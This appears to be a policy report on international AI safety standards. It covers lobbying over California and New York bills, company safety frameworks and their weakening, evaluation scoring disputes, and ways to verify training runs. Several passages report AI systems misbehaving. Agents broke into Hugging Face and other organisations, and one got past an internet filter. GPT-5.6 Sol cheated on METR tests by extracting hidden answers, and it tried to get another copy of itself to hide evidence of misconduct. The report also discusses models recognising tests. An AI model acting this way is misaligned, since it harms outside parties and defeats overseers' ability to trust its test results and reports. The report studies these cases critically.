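In a public letter, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener made the changes it requested. He made several of them and credited the company. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, focused on disclosure, and Anthropic endorsed it before it became law in 2025. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they followed the EU code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. That proposal would have reduced California's control, but it was also a form of mutual recognition, which an international standard would need.

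| Bill | What legislators removed or weakened | Evidence that lobbying caused it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A new state agency; broad powers to sue before any harm | Strong: Anthropic asked for the changes publicly and Wiener credited it |
| SB 53 | Compulsory outside audits | Moderate: developers dislike audits, but Wiener also needed a bill that Newsom would sign after his veto |
| RAISE Act | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk; fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, cut to $3 million | Moderate: industry campaigned hard against the bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul also wanted it to match California's |

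Anthropic, a leading developer, lobbied for changes that weakened SB 1047 but also won the bill its support. Whether this counts as obstruction depends on what would have happened otherwise. The changes made a useful law more likely if the original bill had no chance of becoming law. But if Newsom would have vetoed any version, they did little except set a weaker starting point for the next bill.

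The changes to the RAISE Act are harder to attribute to industry pressure. In November 2025, while the bill awaited Hochul's signature, Leading the Future began its campaign to defeat Bores. Lau and colleagues reported that an affiliated group also announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law. Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The timing is consistent with industry pressure, but New York also had its own reasons to avoid rules that conflicted with California's new law.

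Companies have been less successful in Congress. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed relief from state rules in return for working with the federal government. Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that ban from a budget bill. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) confirms that the industry's effort failed. A federal law that overrides the states could make an international agreement easier by giving the American government a single set of duties to offer other countries, but only if Congress replaced the state laws rather than just removing them.

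### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts four more that joined later. They promised to decide at what point risks would become intolerable, to publish a framework for keeping below that point, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep below it. This is probably the closest that developers from the United States, China and Europe have come to a common stopping rule. But each company chose its own limits, and nobody could enforce the promise.

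The campaign group The Midas Project found that most of the sixteen companies had not kept every part of the promise by February 2025, when the frameworks were due. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) lists Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. By the end of that year, twelve companies had published frameworks and six still had not, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

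Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, carried out the most detailed audit, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They compared the twelve frameworks with risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas. One researcher gave the initial scores in three areas and another in the fourth, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

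| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

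The last row is the most useful for negotiators. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The difference is largest in governance, which covers things such as audits and who can overrule a chief executive. Developers could adopt much of the better governance practice now. Even the best scores for analysing risks are low, which suggests that nobody yet has good methods to copy.

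A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its Seoul promise, because SaferAI's criteria are stricter than anything the companies agreed to. The audit also covers only what companies wrote, so it may overrate a company that writes a good framework and ignores it. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which promised to share its test results but then released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of its testing). SaferAI had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which ranked third.

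An earlier audit, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), gave several companies much higher scores. It graded sixteen companies on how well they had kept promises made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The top six all scored at least 66%, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association. The two audits used different questions, so the lower SaferAI scores don't mean that companies became less careful. The forum publishes guidance on keeping such promises, which may have helped its members, or it may have attracted companies that were already more careful.

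Stelling and colleagues could compare two versions each of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, and found that both companies' frameworks had become weaker. In February 2025, xAI wrote that it "would" take various steps, but by August it mostly wrote that it "may" take them. It had also dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer language and allowed itself to justify releasing a model by arguing that the model added little to the risk competitors already posed.

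Rules of this kind can weaken steadily without anyone breaking them. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each allows itself 10% more risk than the other currently creates. After ten releases, risk would be about 2.6 times its starting level. A common limit would prevent this, because neither developer could use the other's conduct to justify taking more risk.

### Why Anthropic made its pauses conditional

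Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if a model became too capable for the safeguards in place, but dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

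Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors, or if there were strong evidence that everyone developing highly capable models had robust safeguards. These conditions closely match the careful leader in the race models and the assurance game.

The earlier promise was weaker than many people had thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, found that the original policy made an exception for an extreme emergency in which a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in the second version, so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the new policy by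 someone who had pushed for it, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment.

The 2026 revision separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic keeps its existing protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons, but protection against the theft of model weights by well-resourced states is now only an industry recommendation. Anthropic also agreed to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering internal models when they pose significantly greater risks than its public ones.

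Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concludes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and countries harmonised their rules. It acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

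Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could force it to pause. But they think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it really believes that no company can solve the problem alone.

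Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the new conditions, which is a serious weakness. Nobody outside the company can check its estimate of its lead, and a company in a close race has a reason to underestimate its lead. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, in which companies agreed not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own limits, because that promise didn't depend on what anyone else did.

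OpenAI made its safety requirements depend on competitors before Anthropic did. In April 2025, it said it might adjust them if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Seven outside experts grade companies for the index using public information and survey answers. They gave Anthropic a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for stronger regulation, and several companies, including DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't answer its survey. But anyone can check whether the pledges were weakened by comparing versions of the published texts.

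### The pauses and appeals of 2026

Within months of that change, developers did pause some work without waiting for their rivals. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the part of training that prepares its newest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

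OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the company stopped other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. OpenAI then shelved a model it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

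These decisions show that companies can sometimes pause unilaterally despite competition, but they are weaker evidence that a company would accept a long pause. Two weeks is about 15% of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured for the best open-weight model, so OpenAI risked only a small part of its lead over open competitors. It also had commercial reasons to stop. A company whose agents break into other people's systems faces lawsuits and investigations, and customers won't want an agent that ignores its limits. The companies also chose when to pause and resume, whereas a common standard would take away at least part of that choice.

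In September, the leading developers also began to ask for rules. On the 9th, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

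Altman's response is the strongest sign in this record that leading developers will give something up if a rival does too. Evaluators who work inside a company could learn things about its training that it would prefer to keep secret. Their usefulness depends on who chooses them, whether they can publish unfavorable findings and whether the company can remove them. None of the companies in SaferAI's audit had promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

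Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed with the call for a slowdown. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the industry didn't need one and pointed out that Meta had voluntarily delayed a model. His example suggests that a careful company can act alone, but it doesn't address competitors that choose not to. Zuckerberg also has a commercial reason to resist, because Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic and a coordinated slowdown could make it harder to catch up.

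Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already attacked Amodei's position in Paris in June 2025. He said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said and accused him of thinking that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. Huang argued that developers make technology safe by working in the open. This is a serious argument for open research, since outsiders can find faults that a company misses, but it is weaker for a model that gives every user dangerous skills. The argument also suits Nvidia, which sells more chips when more organisations train models.

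Meta and Nvidia nevertheless signed the White House accord on 29 September, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. According to Infobae, the accord provides for internal controls, external audits and oversight by company boards. Companies on both sides of the argument about a slowdown signed it, which suggests that they don't expect it to slow them much. The promise of audits could still matter, because it goes further than some developers' own policies did. Stelling and colleagues had found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mentioned outside expertise in their frameworks without committing to independent audits. Whether the accord has any effect will depend on what the auditors may examine and whether anyone publishes their findings.

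### Does the industry block standards?

Companies have repeatedly weakened proposed rules. Most of those that published safety frameworks in response to the AI Seoul Summit left themselves free to act as they chose at the most important moments.

AI developers don't all want the same rules. Anthropic helped fund a campaign for stricter rules, which outspent Leading the Future. OpenAI has asked for national regulation, while its president helped fund a network that backs lighter rules. OpenAI's request and its president's funding don't necessarily conflict, because a company can want a single federal law that is stricter than current federal rules but looser than New York's original bill. Companies also don't always get what they want, as the Senate's 99 to 1 vote shows.

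Developers most consistently resist outside control over timing and access. They have accepted duties to publish a framework or report an incident much more readily than compulsory audits, and none has given an outsider the power to stop a training run. Their resistance therefore explains the weakness of particular clauses better than the lack of any agreement. It can't explain why the American and Chinese governments haven't agreed on rules that both could impose on developers by law.

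### Do the leaders want to shut out rivals?

Critics also make nearly the opposite accusation, that leading companies support regulation because it protects them from competition. Economists call this regulatory capture. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South had two groups of supporters: Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold more when legal shops were closed. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen compared AI companies that want regulation to the bootleggers. He also has a financial interest, since his firm invests in start-ups that would have to follow the rules.

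The accusation that OpenAI wanted regulation to keep out rivals had good evidence in 2023, when Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most capable models. A licence can keep newcomers out, especially if existing companies help write the test. But in May 2025, Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI had more and stronger competitors by then, including DeepSeek, so a licence would have been more useful for excluding rivals than in 2023. His reversal suggests that OpenAI cared more about its own freedom to release models than about excluding rivals.

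Compliance costs don't much support the accusation either. A standard that cost $5 million a year to follow would take a quarter of a start-up's revenue if it brought in $20 million, but training a frontier model already costs hundreds of millions. SB 53's main duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, also wants international rules to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Such rules would mostly constrain Anthropic and its largest American rivals.

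OpenAI and Anthropic have a clearer commercial interest in restricting open weights and chip exports. A ban on releasing powerful open-weight models would remove free alternatives to their products, and tighter export controls would slow their Chinese competitors. Both companies could sincerely believe that these restrictions reduce danger and still profit from them, so their support doesn't show which motive matters more. The Chinese government could object whatever the motive, because the effect on Chinese companies is the same.

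A rule can be justified even when its supporters profit from it. Bootleggers profited from bans on Sunday liquor sales, but their profits didn't show whether those sales caused harm. Negotiators can ask whether a company that supports a rule would still accept it if the company were behind its competitors. A requirement to keep models off the open internet during cyberattack tests easily meets this standard, since any developer can cause an accident and the precaution burdens them all about equally. It is less clear that supporters of a complete ban on powerful open-weight models would accept it if they were behind. Leading developers would have less opportunity to exclude others under a rule that set the same limit on dangerous capabilities for every model and let each developer show how it would stay below that limit. Open-weight developers would still find this rule harder to meet, because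 they can't recall a model after releasing it.

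## Whether safety can be measured and compliance checked

A rule that sets the same limit on dangerous capabilities for every model needs a test that gives the same result whoever runs it. If the rule is international, each government also needs to know whether developers abroad ran the test and acted on the result. Both are difficult because evaluators still disagree about how to score even a model they can test directly, and most tools for checking a rival's training runs exist only as designs.

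### One model, several scores

METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, encountered the scoring problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

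METR normally counts a cheated task as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a news site. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

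If a standard required developers to pause once a model's horizon passed 24 hours, Sol would be under the limit by the first count and over it by the other two. The right count depends on the standard's purpose. A customer who wants working software has no use for a cheated answer, but a regulator worried about break-ins could reasonably treat a successful attack on the test as proof that the model can break into systems. METR concluded that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models, but it relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

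The software around a model can affect its test result as much as the scoring method does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, and a program called a harness shows the model each position and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company, and a model using it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 62.7% with it. The second harness uses OpenAI features designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. With that harness, Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with reasoning set to "none".

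OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder reported that Sol had scored 7.8% because the harness discarded its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that a uniform set-up keeps comparisons fair. Some readers never learned that Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9% came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, set the two figures side by side.

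OpenAI wanted a high score on these puzzles. But developers would prefer a low score on a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, because a high score could delay a release. They could easily get a low score by using a harness that discards the model's reasoning. A common standard could require every developer to use the same harness, which would treat companies alike but may miss what a criminal could do with better tools. It could instead require each developer to use the best harness available. This would measure the danger more accurately, but someone would have to check that the developer really tried.

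Neither benchmark measures danger directly, and people disagree about how well such scores predict performance on ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart badly overstates how long a real research task AI can finish. He relies on OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI, which outsiders can't easily check either. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

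Models perform unevenly on the new tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did better at coding, where a computer can check the answer. A single overall score would hide that difference and could make a model look safer than it is, because models are strongest at tasks with clear results, and an attacker can easily tell whether a break-in has worked.

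### Models that recognise tests

METR also noticed that Sol reasoned about its test environment. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave well only during tests, or hide a skill it would use later. METR's results don't show that Sol did either, and its cheating tended to raise its score. But OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

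METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI detected and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because training could have taught that model to avoid detection. A clean test result could therefore mean either that a model is safe or that it has become better at passing tests. METR thinks that testing a finished model before release can't show which is true. Evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which few companies would give to another country's government.

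### Compute thresholds that drift

A compute threshold avoids most of these disputes because a count of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on a model's behaviour or the harness used to test it. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, as they did with Kimi K2.5, so a fixed threshold covers a smaller share of dangerous models each year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. They used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 23 over the three years that a typical ISO standard takes to develop, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to roughly 4 × 10^23 to cover equally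 capable models. The factor is about 6 with a halving every 14 months and about 147 with one every five months.

That range is wide enough for governments to dispute. A government whose companies train just under the limit could argue for the slow estimate, while one that wanted to restrain those companies could cite the fast one, and both estimates would be consistent with the evidence. The estimates also measure how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to whether they can help with a cyberattack. They leave out gains from post-training and from extra computation during use, so dangerous skills could be improving faster than the estimates suggest.

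Lowering the threshold regularly would keep it useful but would bring in more organisations each time, including universities and small companies that pose little risk. A standard could use the threshold only to decide which models must be tested. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would then lose some time but could continue working.

### Following one training run

Two reports set out how governments could check training in another country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates dozens of methods by feasibility and the years of research each still needed. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper,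 describes six layers of verification and draws on 18 interviews with experts. Both assume that a government with a large budget might try to cheat. Their assessments are informed judgements about methods that are mostly untested between rival states.

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above a certain size, and a developer declares a 90-day run at a site with 20,000 AI chips. The table shows the main checks a foreign government could ask for. The times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024.

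| Check | What it detects | What it misses | Time to develop | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with inspectors counting them | Chips missing from a declared site | Chips that never entered the register | Under a year | Where chips are and how many |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Attempts to combine the groups for a large run | Training methods that need little communication | Under a year | The layout of the site, but no code |
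| Power and activity readings, compared with an approved sample | Work that differs from the sample | Training disguised to resemble the sample | Under two years | Code, while inspectors record the sample |
| Re-running parts of the training | False records of the declared run | Any run that the developer didn't declare | 1 to 5 years | Weights, code and data, inside a trusted data centre |
| Inspectors reading code | Forbidden work in the code they see | Code that the developer hides or swaps | No new technology | Training methods |
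| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites, secret runs and false records | Projects whose staff stay silent | No new technology | Whatever the staff know |

Fewer than 20 plants make AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory, then use serial numbers and cameras to confirm that it stays at its declared site. Future chips could report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply shows roughly how far the chip is from the server. Scher and Thiergart expected this feature to take two to four years to develop. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could still make it appear to be somewhere else.

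Tracking chips is more reliable than searching for buildings. A site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a government could hide it fairly easily. Twenty such sites linked together could do the work of one 100,000-chip data centre. Scher and Thiergart think a government bent on cheating would accept 30% higher costs to spread its chips out this way. But a new chip register would miss any chips hidden before it began, so starting early is valuable.

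Once inspectors know which chips are at the site, they have to account for what the chips did. In the example, 20,000 chips over 90 days provide 1.8 million chip-days. The developer says the declared run took 1 million and answering customers' requests took 600,000, which leaves 200,000 unexplained. If a forbidden run needs 500,000, the unexplained chip-days seem too few for one.

The developer could still have found time for the forbidden run by overstating how much computation its declared run used. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 10^25 operations but uses 1.5 × 10^25 because of this repetition. A developer that claimed this much repetition but avoided it would free a third of the declared run's time, or about 333,000 chip-days. Together with the 200,000 unexplained chip-days, that is enough for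 the forbidden run. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes better estimating how much computation a job should need.

Inspectors can narrow the gap by showing that some chips couldn't have joined a large run. Training links thousands of chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas answering a text request needs at most a few hundred. If inspectors limit each group of 128 chips to a slow outside connection, the group can still serve customers but can't contribute efficiently to a bigger run. Cameras and site visits are enough to check this. The limits would hinder services that handle images or video, and better methods for training across distant sites could defeat them. They also can't apply to the chips in the declared run, which need fast connections.

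Measuring electricity use is less intrusive still, but a developer could probably disguise training as ordinary use by making it about 20% slower. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors read the code once, while the chips do approved work, and record the pattern of power use and network activity. The inspectors would ask to see the code again only if that pattern changed.

To let a verifier check the declared run, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used between them. The verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. If a record has 1,000 intervals and 100 are false, repeating 20 of them has about an 88% chance of catching at least one. If only 10 are false, the chance is 18%, so sampling would probably miss a small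 deception. A developer might also design data that passes the check but isn't what it used in training, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need tests to catch this.

Repeating the computation requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the weights or falsify the result. No such data centre exists. An alternative might be to enclose each chip and a small secure processor in a case that destroys the chip if opened. The processor could record what the chip does or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is two to five years away, and each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the design.

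Inspectors with full access to the code could already recognise a forbidden run without new hardware, if they could be certain that the chips were running that code. Employees may be the only source of information about an undeclared site. If each of 300 people who knew about a secret run had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would. With 30 people, the chance would be 26%. A government could therefore reduce the risk of exposure by telling fewer people. It could also use threats or rewards to keep all its staff silent, in which case their chances of reporting would not be independent. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes almost ready to use but call their effectiveness unclear.

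Baker and colleagues argue that a complete version of any one of their six verification layers could verify compliance on its own, so several together would catch what one missed. The layers may be less independent in practice than in theory, because a government that controls a site, its power supply and its staff could interfere with all of them.

### Why a safety case is harder to check

A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer may argue that the model lacks the ability to cause one, that outside controls would stop it, that it behaves well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. A treaty could require developers to have their safety case approved by an international body before they go ahead.

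Inspectors check computation by comparing one number with a limit that applies only during the training run. A safety case contains many claims that still matter after the run. If one claim is that a filter will block requests for help with weapons, inspectors have to know about every running copy of the model and confirm that the filter is working on each. Scher and Thiergart's most promising solution is to keep the weights in a small number of secure data centres and watch those closely. This can't work for an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the filter.

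The developer must also have run the experiments described in its safety case. Repeating them could confirm some of the results, but not whether the developer left out experiments that went badly. The developer also has reasons to depart from its plan later. If the safety case covers using a model only for internal AI research, for example, the developer can't use it to run a pharmaceutical business, however profitable that would be.

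A developer could comply perfectly and still be relying on a bad safety argument, so somebody has to judge the argument. Early in 2026, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models and thought it generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about AI that speeds up AI research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. The argument used a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it completely.

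In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR had by then compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and internal data, and found that the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic had invited this scrutiny. Between rival governments, an inspector could easily demonstrate that a developer had used twice the permitted computation, but doubts about a survey would look like an excuse to delay a competitor.

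### Inspection and secrets

Access that helps inspectors catch cheating can also help a rival. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) describes this trade-off for weapons. A state will limit its arms only if it can see whether the other side is doing the same. But inspection intrusive enough to reveal cheating may also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. If even the least intrusive inspection that would work creates a security risk that outweighs the agreement's benefits, the two sides will not agree, even though both would prefer to spend less on arms.

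The earlier calculation about whether to sign a pact can include the loss of secrets through inspection. In that example, a country that stood to gain 10 points and thought its rival as likely to cheat as not needed a chance of detection above 80% to sign. If inspection also loses it 2 points in secrets, whatever the rival does, the chance must be above 88%. If it loses 5 points, even certain detection isn't enough. Asking for more access to improve detection can therefore make signing less attractive.

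For AI, the secrets at stake are mainly model weights and training methods. Weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model. But governments can check the file without reading it, by having a computer turn the weights into a short code called a hash, which changes if the weights change. If the hash of the model that inspectors tested matches the hash of the model in use, they are the same model. Secure areas within chips could calculate the hash and run an approved test without showing the weights to the tester or the test questions to the developer. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, Nvidia's version of these secure areas worked only on single-chip set-ups and was not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. They estimated that a reliable version was one to four years away.

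Training methods are harder to protect because a person who has seen them can remember them after leaving. A hash does not help when the inspector has to understand what the developer did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the difficulty even with a friendly reviewer. Over about 11 weeks, METR saw internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

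Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publication would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR. That is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy also suits Anthropic commercially. Readers can't tell how much of the redacted material posed that risk and how much was commercially sensitive.

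The arrangement suggests a partial solution. METR saw the evidence, freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, and told readers where the redactions mattered. Governments could similarly let an inspector see everything and report only whether the developer had complied. But both governments would have to trust the inspector, and the United States and China have no equivalent of METR that both would accept. The terms of the inspection would also matter. In the June test of Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

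Other proposals try to reduce the need for trust. Inspectors could live at the site and have limited contact with their own country, though they could still share what they learned after returning home. A trusted data centre could answer questions with only yes or no, but enough well-chosen questions could still reveal a method one detail at a time, so a treaty would have to fix the questions in advance. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that the two sides jointly build an AI system to inspect models and code without passing on what it learns. Both sides would first have to know that the system was honest, which is hard to test when models can recognise tests.

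The trade-off is much weaker for containment than for training methods, because an American company loses little if a Chinese developer copies how the company keeps a model off the internet during a cyberattack test.

### What governments could check now

Inspectors could verify that a developer isolates such tests from the internet by examining the network equipment and trying to make a connection, without seeing the model. They would also need to monitor the equipment between visits, because somebody could reconnect it. They could count chips at declared sites and watch a developer demonstrate that it can shut a model down. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework. Regulators can enforce a deadline for reporting incidents when the victim is outside the company, as Hugging Face was, because the victim has its own record of when the intrusion happened. If the incident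 stays inside the laboratory, regulators depend on staff to tell them.

Inspectors could partly check compliance with a rule that requires a particular test. They could watch the test and confirm the score, but they couldn't be sure that the model had shown its full ability. Without secure hardware, they would also have trouble proving that the model they tested was the version the company later used. Current methods therefore can't verify compliance with a rule that a model must lack a dangerous skill.

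Whether a limit on training computation can be checked depends on who might cheat. A national regulator can demand a company's records and punish it for lying, and the company would struggle to hide thousands of chips from its own government. These checks could work now for a training run that the company has declared. A government checking on another country has to consider that the other state might be helping to hide the chips, and nobody can yet rule out a secret run spread over many small sites. Inspectors also could not confirm that every copy of a model in another country was following an approved safety case.

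Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful. They think governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because inspectors with wide access can make up for much of the missing technology. Those inspectors would see the code and methods that companies and governments most want to protect. Secure processors and trusted data centres would let companies and governments reveal less, but would take years to build and test. Governments that might want this hardware for a later treaty would therefore have to start funding it before agreeing to one.

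## What earlier international agreements suggest

Rival governments have agreed before to limit technologies that were profitable or useful in war. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Basel accord on bank capital mainly constrained companies, while the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons constrained states. Enforcement differs too. Montreal's members restrict trade with non-members, and banks that ignored the Basel standard risked losing access to financial markets in New York and London. Inspectors visit nuclear sites, but nobody checks compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

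### Ozone and DuPont's change of interest

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed this for more than a decade. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, scaled back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely. Britain and France, which also had large CFC exporters, opposed deep cuts.

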